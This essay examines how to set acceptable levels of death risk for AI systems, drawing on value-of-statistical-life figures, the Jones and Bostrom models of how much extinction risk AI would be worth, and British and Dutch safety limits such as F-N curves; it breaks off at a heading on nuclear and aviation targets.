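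The Department of Health and Human Services uses a value per statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The department also converts the VSL into a value per year of life. An average 40-year-old has about 41 years left, which count as 23.1 years when future years are discounted at 3% a year, so each year is worth about $611,000.

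Official British figures are much lower. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, puts the transport department's value for preventing a death at £1.14 million in 2000 prices. That value had risen to around £1.8 million by the time The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the method behind it invalid and proposed £8.59 million instead. The Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation use the same value as the transport department. Even with a few years' inflation added, £1.8 million is less than a quarter of the American figures.

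The EPA was one of two US agencies that changed how they value deaths in early 2026. In January, it announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (EPA, 2026). It argued that its past estimates gave a false sense of precision, especially when it applied one national average value to every ton of pollution, and said it would resume valuing these benefits once it was confident in its models. The announcement came in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines. That analysis estimates the industry's net savings at $34–87 million over eight years but reports the change in pollution only in tons.

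The EPA did not adopt a VSL of zero, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). But a benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to a total in dollars. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson gives the example of an earlier limit on fine particles. The EPA had expected it to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032, with benefits of over $22 billion and costs of about $590 million. Without the health benefits, that rule looks like a loss of nearly $590 million. Robinson agrees that the EPA should describe uncertainty better but argues that a wide range is more useful than no figure.

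In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that told its analysts to also test their results with a VSL for children of $26 million, twice the adult value. In its Federal Register notice, the Commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, with respondents such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of a person's life would halve on their 18th birthday. It also cited a 2025 executive order that brought it under White House guidance on such analyses. The Commission went back to a single value for all ages, as other federal agencies use. An AI designer who uses one VSL for everyone also gives children the same value as adults, perhaps without intending to.

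### Using the VSL as a penalty weight

The VSL works best for decisions like the ones used to estimate it. Suppose a delivery AI can save $2 of time and fuel by taking a road that adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash. At $14.2 million per death, the expected harm is $1.42, so the AI takes the road. Drivers make this kind of choice all the time, and an AI that refused every such risk could make almost no deliveries.

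It gives a much stranger answer for the power grid. With savings of $1 billion a year and 1,000 deaths in a disaster, a VSL of $3.5 million lets the AI accept a yearly risk of 1 in 3.5. A VSL of $35.7 million, higher than 95% of the published wage estimates, lowers the limit only to 1 in 36. That is still more than 25,000 times the region's limit of 1 in a million, so settling the disputes about publication bias would not close the gap. Pricing a disaster as a sum of separate deaths affects the result far more than the choice of VSL does.

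Even for separate deaths, a wage-based value may not suit risks imposed by an AI, because workers choose their jobs and are paid for the danger, while grid residents may have no choice and might see none of the savings. Economists can reply that the VSL still measures how people trade money for small changes in their own risk, and that analysts can add a premium if people mind imposed or dreaded deaths more. US agencies already use wage-based values for transport safety, where travellers aren't paid for the danger. At a VSL of $14.2 million, fair payment for a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk would be $142 a year for each resident. But the AI's calculation comes out the same if the utility keeps the savings and residents receive nothing.

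Some workers don't receive this pay either. Viscusi found that VSL estimates from samples of nonwhite workers were about $11 million lower, which implies little or no compensation for fatal risk. He attributes the gap to the worse terms employers offer these workers, so it doesn't show that they care less about dying. An AI that learned a separate VSL for each group from wage data would mistake this unfairness for a preference and put a value close to zero on preventing their deaths. Agencies avoid this by applying one average VSL to everyone.

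People in dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most people do. If half the residents of a town would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $500 a year and the other half would want $5,000, an employer who needs only a few workers will pay $500. A wage study would then give a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million, although the average over the whole town is $27.5 million. An AI that exposes everyone to the risk also exposes the half who would want $5,000.

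Economists have partial answers to the concern that people who take dangerous jobs mind risk less than others do. Many studies cover workers in all kinds of jobs, including office jobs, and some use statistical methods to try to isolate differences in risk that don't come from workers' own preferences. Surveys can also reach people who would never take a dangerous job, though publication bias makes their results hard to rely on. If self-selection does bias the wage estimates, it probably lowers them, so a designer who uses them should expect the AI to take somewhat more risk than the public would want.

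### Paying to avoid a risk and accepting payment to bear it

A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay to avoid a risk, and their willingness to accept is the least they would take to bear it. For tiny risks, standard theory says the two are almost equal. For large risks they differ more, because a person's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand.

A simple model shows where this starts to matter. Suppose a person has $1 million of lifetime wealth, their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, and their VSL for tiny risks is $10 million. For a risk p, the amounts are

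willingness to pay = $1 million × (1 − e^(−10p))

willingness to accept = $1 million × (e^(10p/(1 − p)) − 1)

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $632,000 | $2.0 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $993,000 | $22 billion |

If there is a ceiling on how much wellbeing money can bring, then above some level of risk no payment is enough.

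Regulators mostly ask about willingness to pay, since a safety rule reduces a risk people already face. An AI that creates a new danger takes safety away from people who had it, so willingness to accept is the better measure. Economists can fairly reply that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is only for small risks, where the two measures barely differ, and that wage studies already measure what people accept. In this model, willingness to accept is only about 3% above the VSL figure even in the isolated town of 20,000 people, where the grid AI gives each resident a 1 in 200 yearly risk of death. The gap may be larger for real people, who in experiments often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

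The defence fails for human extinction, because each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. If that probability is 1 in 10, the VSL calculation gives half of what this person would demand to accept the risk.

### Income and the price of a life

Richer people can spend more on safety, so the VSL rises with income. The income elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Economists use it to estimate values for countries that have few studies of their own:

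VSL in a country = US VSL × (income in that country / US income)^e

Viscusi and Aldy found that the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi used survey evidence and found about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

The choice of elasticity makes a large difference. An American who earns $70,000 a year and has a VSL of $14.2 million would pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is 2% of a year's income. For someone elsewhere who earns $1,400, an elasticity of 0.55 gives a VSL of about $1.65 million and a payment of $165 to remove the same risk, or 12% of a year's income. That seems unlikely for someone who struggles to afford food. An elasticity of 1.0 gives a VSL of $284,000 and a payment of $28, which is again 2%.

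The more realistic elasticity has an ugly result when used in an AI objective. Suppose the same grid AI operates in a country with a tenth of American income, where the VSL is $1.42 million. If it still saves $1 billion a year, it will accept up to a 70% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, compared with 7% in the United States. A developer that sold the system worldwide and set the penalty weight country by country would build this difference into the system.

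Economists argue that lower values respect poor people's own priorities. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes the VSL as the willingness of the people a policy affects to exchange their own income for lower risk. If a government applied the American value to people who earn $7,000 a year, it could make them spend $1,420 each, a fifth of their income, to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, when they might prefer to spend the money on food or school. This argument is convincing when the people at risk keep the money saved, but not when it goes to a company or to customers in a richer country.

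One way to tell these cases apart is to count a dollar as worth more to a poorer person. *The Green Book* does this for groups within the UK:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Suppose a designer applied the same formula across countries, with American income as the reference. A dollar to someone with a tenth of that income would count about 20 times as much. If the people at risk also receive the $1 billion in savings, the weight applies to both the savings and the deaths, so the AI's limit stays at 70%. If the savings go to Americans, the weight applies only to the deaths. Each death then counts as about $28 million, twice the American value, and the limit falls to 1 in 28.

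## Economic models of how much extinction risk AI could be worth

The value of a statistical life (VSL) suits small risks and modest benefits, but advanced AI might bring very large benefits, such as an end to most disease, along with some chance of human extinction. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%, mainly because they make different assumptions about wealth, longer lives and people not yet born.

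### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. If society runs it for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume c every year from then on. If death counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

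e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is a person's wellbeing from a year of life with consumption c.

One more year with the AI raises consumption by a fraction g. That adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption. It also adds a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. Society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

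Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the VSL. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million and 40 years remain, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes a year.

Suppose growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. Another year of AI then gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%, so it is worth starting. At a yearly risk of 2% the loss is 12%, and society should never switch the AI on. (Jones says plainly that he made up both risk figures.)

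In the 1% case, society should stop once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the shape of u(c), for which Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ, called risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, where log c replaces the second term, doubling a person's consumption adds the same wellbeing however rich they already are. In that case, society runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accepts a total extinction risk of 1 in 3. At γ = 2, society stops running the AI after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

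The result also depends on the assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at $611,000, or about 15 years of consumption. That is above ten, so by that measure society should never switch the AI on, even at a 1% yearly risk. Poorer people have more to gain. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%.

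### The extinction-risk cutoff

Jones's second model turns the choice into a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, which immediately kills everyone with probability δ, or never adopts it. Adopting is better as long as δ is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

The extinction-risk cutoff is the highest risk of extinction at which AI would still be worth having. In the model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the annual death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%.

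| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These are the figures in the September 2023 draft, and its formula reproduces them. An economics journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Jones has since summarised its surprising finding in the same terms, saying that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

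In the row for γ = 2, extra wealth adds little to wellbeing. If consumption today is 1, a year of life gives wellbeing of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would also deliver much of that improvement eventually. Total future welfare, with later years counting for less, is 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoff for 10% growth is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", meaning the moment when growth becomes infinite.

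Longer lives have no such ceiling. In the baseline, each future year counts for 2% less than the one before, half because of discounting and half because people die. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth about a third more. Welfare with 10% growth then rises from 341.7 to 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Longer lives alone would account for about 25 percentage points of that 29%. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as in the same units, since both concern years of life.

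The choice of γ therefore matters a great deal when AI brings only wealth, but hardly matters when AI also extends life. Valuing a year of life at ten years of consumption instead of six has a similar effect. With γ = 2, it lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to about 3% for growth alone, but only from 29% to about 27% when the death rate also halves. To use these results, a designer would need to know how much longer AI would let people live, which nobody knows. Jones warned that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

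### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

A society that is going to build the AI anyway still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

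Jones's full model assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, or 8.3% if either the risk or the value of life is halved. In most of the cases Jones tried, it is best to spend at least 1% of GDP, except where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

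The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life used to calculate it. Spending at that rate for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and, by the model's own formula, lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model measures spending against ten years of income and values a life at 180 of those ten-year units, but $10 million is about 180 single years of consumption. With consistent units, the baseline case would justify no spending.

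The simpler argument still holds, because the first safety measures may be far cheaper than Jones assumes. Spending 0.1% of GDP for ten years costs about $850 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by 1 in 12,000.

This argument does not depend on valuing future generations. Jones credits Shulman and Thornley with the same point, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risks even if it gives no weight to people not yet born. For example, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would prevent about 34,000 expected deaths among Americans alive today. At a VSL of $10 million, that is worth $340 billion to the United States alone. A government that already uses the VSL for road safety would need a reason not to use it for extinction risk.

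### Bostrom's surgery patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction risk an academic subject, usually by stressing how many future lives extinction would prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view, considering only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day.

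His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The general formula also allows for a better quality of life:

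x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m is the yearly death rate, q is the quality of a year of life, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the launch. If life also became twice as good, the 33% would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting future years at 3%, as Bostrom does in later models, lowers it to 44% if nothing else changes. He also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the last, using an estimate from health economics. Without discounting, this adjustment lowers the 97% only to about 93%. The same estimate implies that a typical person would accept up to a 40% chance of dying now to double their remaining years, which seems high. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a 50% chance of dying for the same gain.

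### How long to wait

Society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's first timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, but people keep dying in the meantime. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Rearranging it gives a risk threshold. Society should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

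(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The threshold depends on the yearly chance of dying before the launch, about 2.5%, and how much safer the launch becomes in a year, but not on how dangerous the AI was to begin with. When safety research is slow, waiting reduces the danger only a little, so the acceptable risk in the model is enormous. Developers held to this kind of threshold would be allowed to take more risk if their safety work were slower, which would be a bad incentive.

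More detailed versions change the timing, but the best wait is still fairly short in most cases. With 3% discounting, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down again. That is a reason to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance.

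The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the wait.

Bostrom does not present the 97% as an acceptable risk. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret or military projects.

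### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the disclaimer is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that rushing is wise, while Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom's paper states its person-affecting view in both the abstract and the conclusion, but the surgery analogy is easy to quote without it. Bostrom defended the paper in the forum by arguing that a full moral view may have several parts and that it helps to study them one at a time.

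Häggström's objection about preferences bears more directly on a risk threshold. The models calculate what would be good for people from assumptions about their wellbeing. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. Overriding them for their own good would be paternalistic. He offers no survey to support his guess about what people would accept, but Bostrom's model doesn't rest on such evidence either. Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from what his model implies, for example because they expect different risks or care about other people.

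Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning such consent. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a surgery patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a developer permission to act on the result, because the risk would fall on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

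Another critic in the forum pointed out that if only 3,000 billionaires received the longer lives, average life expectancy would hardly change. Another objected that Bostrom compares long life with death and leaves out worse outcomes, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Either possibility would lower the acceptable risk. The acceptable risk would also be lower if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, because people could then wait much longer for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and his paper models this case, but he thinks progress against ageing has been slow.

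### Extinction as a sum of separate deaths

Jones and Bostrom both treat extinction as everyone alive dying at once, and count no loss beyond those deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse and that their view could justify stricter cutoffs.

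A forum commenter used this to argue against Bostrom. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not, and that the second option also creates extreme inequality. His reply weakens the comparison but does not explain why the loss of all future generations should be given no weight.

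Even if extinction is counted only as the sum of individual deaths, an ordinary benefit justifies very little risk. If a power-grid AI saves $1 billion a year and its failure could kill all eight billion people, pricing each death at $10 million gives a break-even probability of 1 in 80 million a year. The cutoffs of 5% or 30% come from assuming enormous benefits, so they do not justify the same risk for an AI that does routine work.

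### People not yet born

Bostrom's limit falls quickly once future people count. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another F years at its present size, so that extinction also costs about F years of future life for each person alive now. If those future lives would be equally good with or without AI, the inequality becomes

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

and the highest acceptable risk is

x = 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

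The limit is 12% if F is 10,000 years and about 0.14% if F is a million years. For the limit to fall to 1 in a million, F would have to be about 1.4 billion years, or future people would have to count for more in some other way.

Giving even limited weight to future generations can justify a much longer wait before launching AI, which greatly reduces the risk. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. By the model's formula, the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect around 1,000 more years of life.

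Bostrom argued in the discussion that governments behave more as if they care about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. One supporter added that people save little for the distant future and have fewer children than before. The supporter also cited research in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Critics replied that countries plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

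Jones's cutoffs include people born later, but his discount rate exceeds the birth rate by one percentage point. The cutoffs are therefore the same as for someone who ignored all future births and discounted their own future at 1% a year.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the effect on the cutoff depends on how AI changes mortality. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while people die later. In another example, Jones fixes births at one million a year for 10,000 years. Halving the death rate then doubles the population, and the cutoff is close to 50%.

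### Adopting later

That 91% is based on the assumption that refusing the AI today means giving up longer lives forever. If society could build a safer version later, refusing today would only delay the benefit, and future generations would still get nearly all of it.

Even people who put little weight on the future should accept much less risk if waiting would make AI safer. Jones's cutoff is 29% when γ = 2, growth is 10% and AI halves the death rate. But if society could wait ten years and then adopt the same AI at half the risk, adopting now would be better only if today's risk were below about 10%. If ten years of work would remove the risk entirely, the limit would be about 6%. Jones notes that delay can be worthwhile even when the risk is already below his cutoff.

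*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses. According to a 2025 correction, the original code did not always find the best policy, and the corrected code selects a pause in some cases where the original did not.

People would keep dying during a delay, and Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He accepts that even his person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development if people could become safe both individually and collectively. A threshold for adopting AI therefore has to account for how quickly waiting would reduce the risk, as well as how large the benefits might be.

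## What accident records and safety regulations show societies accept

Jones and Bostrom had to assume how much people value wealth and longer lives. Accident records instead show which dangerous activities a society has continued and how many deaths they caused. Governments have also had to specify in safety regulations how much risk they permit. Both sources are evidence of revealed preference, whose main weakness is that a society can live with a risk for decades without ever having chosen it.

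### Starr's comparison of risks and benefits

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, compared the death rates of common activities with their benefits. He measured risk as the chance of death per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing, he took the benefit to be what the average participant spends on them in a year. For involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, he used the activity's contribution to a person's yearly income. He drew three tentative conclusions:

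- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- Accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease seems to be the yardstick by which people judge other risks.

A designer could turn Starr's findings into a limit. The average person's chance of dying is about one in a million per hour, mostly from disease. If people accept that level for voluntary risks, the involuntary level is a thousandth of it, or one in a billion per hour, about 1 in 114,000 a year. The grid AI from the first section, at its break-even point, exposes the average resident to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A disaster that killed 1,000 people every ten years would nearly meet this limit, because Starr measured each person's risk without considering whether people die together.

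Starr's method assumes that the risks society accepts are acceptable. He thought society had reached a reasonable balance between benefit and risk by trial, error and correction, and that the balance was stable enough to guide later decisions. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood safety, describes this as treating "is" as "ought". One of Jongejan's examples is a poor man who drives an old, unsafe car to work because he has no other way to get there. Anyone inferring acceptable risk from accident statistics would wrongly conclude that he tolerates a high risk.

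People may also have misjudged the odds, and accident records don't include what they believed the odds were. In a 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, Starr said that he had described a historical balance and had not tried to advocate any standard.

### The reanalysis by Otway and Cohen

Others used Starr's numbers less carefully, sometimes as if they were laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975) therefore refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences* and found that it supported little of his mathematics.

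Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their hourly wage. But people in safe jobs get paid too, so most of a miner's wage can't be compensation for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour from the wage as pay for the work itself, the relationship became roughly linear.

An invented example shows how subtracting a base wage can change the apparent relationship between risk and benefit. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $3.00 and has a 73% higher death rate. The second wage is 1.2 times the first, and 1.2³ is about 1.73, so risk appears to rise with the cube of the benefit. But if the benefit is only the pay above the $2 base, it doubles from 50 cents to $1, while the risk does not quite double.

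For everyday activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Whether driving is involuntary is debatable. Natural hazards have no benefit to measure, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. The point for electric power was also doubtful. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on the income the country would lose without it, while the utilities' share of the economy suggested at most $100.

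The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risk follow different powers of benefit, so they eventually cross and no single ratio can separate them. If people accepted 1,000 times more voluntary than involuntary risk at one level of benefit, the curves would meet once the benefit was about five times larger. Otway and Cohen agreed that people care about having control over a risk and the chance to avoid it, which surveys can test more directly, but they considered any particular ratio speculative.

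Starr's approach nevertheless survives in Dutch flood protection. TU Delft gives a limit on individual risk of the form

yearly risk of death < β × 1 in 10,000

The 1 in 10,000 is roughly the risk that young men face in traffic. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, and ranges from 100 for mountaineering to 0.01 for living near a factory. For flooding, β is 0.1, so the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, which the Dutch government also proposed in 2014. If a flood would kill a tenth of the people exposed, this limit allows the dikes to fail once in 10,000 years. Deriving β from accident statistics assumes that a society wanted the death rate it has.

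### Britain's three regions

Official limits are more explicit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
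| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more |

In the middle region, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so a measure that prevents one expected death per century is worth £10,000 a year. An operator can't refuse it just because it costs £15,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, the operator would have to pay up to £100,000 a year.

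In an AI objective, this corresponds to a ceiling on risk combined with a penalty weight that favours safety. An AI with only the ceiling would have no reason to take an easy precaution once its risk was below that ceiling.

HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of oil and chemical installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger and, after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later estimated the risk around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard installations and found that about 50 exceeded the criterion.

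### Frequency–number curves and the Dutch limit

A criterion for 50 deaths leaves open what the limit should be for 1,000. Engineers deal with this by drawing a frequency–number curve, or F-N curve. For each number of deaths n, the curve gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, and the limit is usually a straight line on the same graph:

frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

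C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the steepness of the line. If a site can have only one kind of accident, which kills n people, the line permits n × C / n^α expected deaths a year. When α is 1, this is always C, so one accident with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. When α is above 1, the line permits fewer expected deaths the more people each accident kills, which is catastrophe aversion.

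The Dutch limit for hazardous installations had a C of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 2:

| Deaths in the accident | Limit with α = 1 | Dutch limit (α = 2) | Expected deaths a year at the Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

A penalty weight that reproduces the Dutch line would have to count each death in a 1,000-death accident as 100 times worse than a death in a 10-death accident. One argument for such a weight is that large accidents also damage a community's ability to function. An argument against it is that money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more people elsewhere. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) examines whether aversion to disasters is rational when a risk-neutral rule would save the most lives.

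Jongejan reports that the limits regulators use have slopes anywhere between 1 and 2, and the cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences counted every death equally, however many came at once. α = 2 therefore shouldn't be read as a measurement of how the Dutch feel about disasters. The level of the line varied even more than its slope. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (2010), estimated that IJsselmonde, an area near Rotterdam, had a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of a flood that would kill 1,341 people on average. Measured against a line of the same slope, that risk was 150,000 times the limit for a chemical plant. An area that houses many thousands of people isn't directly comparable to one factory, and moving it out of reach of the sea would be far more expensive, but a fixed national aversion to mass death can't explain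 a gap that large.

The Dutch limit also arose somewhat by accident. Officials designed it for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), then extended it to refineries and other sites, and tried unsuccessfully to extend it to airports. A former senior official told Jongejan that politicians thought it unfeasible to adopt anything less strict than the LPG limit. In January 2024, a new planning law replaced the test of group risk with zones around hazardous sites, where planners must consider fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. The limit on individual risk is still 1 in a million a year.

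F-N limits can also rank options badly. For example, a site with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100 people and a 99 in 10 million chance of killing ten just meets the Dutch line at both points. A redesign removes the larger accident but raises the chance of the smaller one to 105 in 10 million. Expected deaths fall by about 4%, yet the redesigned site fails because the limit for ten or more deaths is 100 in 10 million. An AI with this line as its ceiling would keep the original design. Jongejan shows that the conflict with expected utility is general. The line caps the chance of each size of accident separately, so removing one danger can't offset an increase in another.

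A second flaw is that the result depends on where one site ends and the next begins. A plant with a 2 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100 people is over the Dutch line. If its owner splits it into two companies that each carry half the risk, both pass, though the neighbours are as likely to die as before. An AI developer could do the same by splitting one service across several models or subsidiaries.

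### Nuclear and aviation targets

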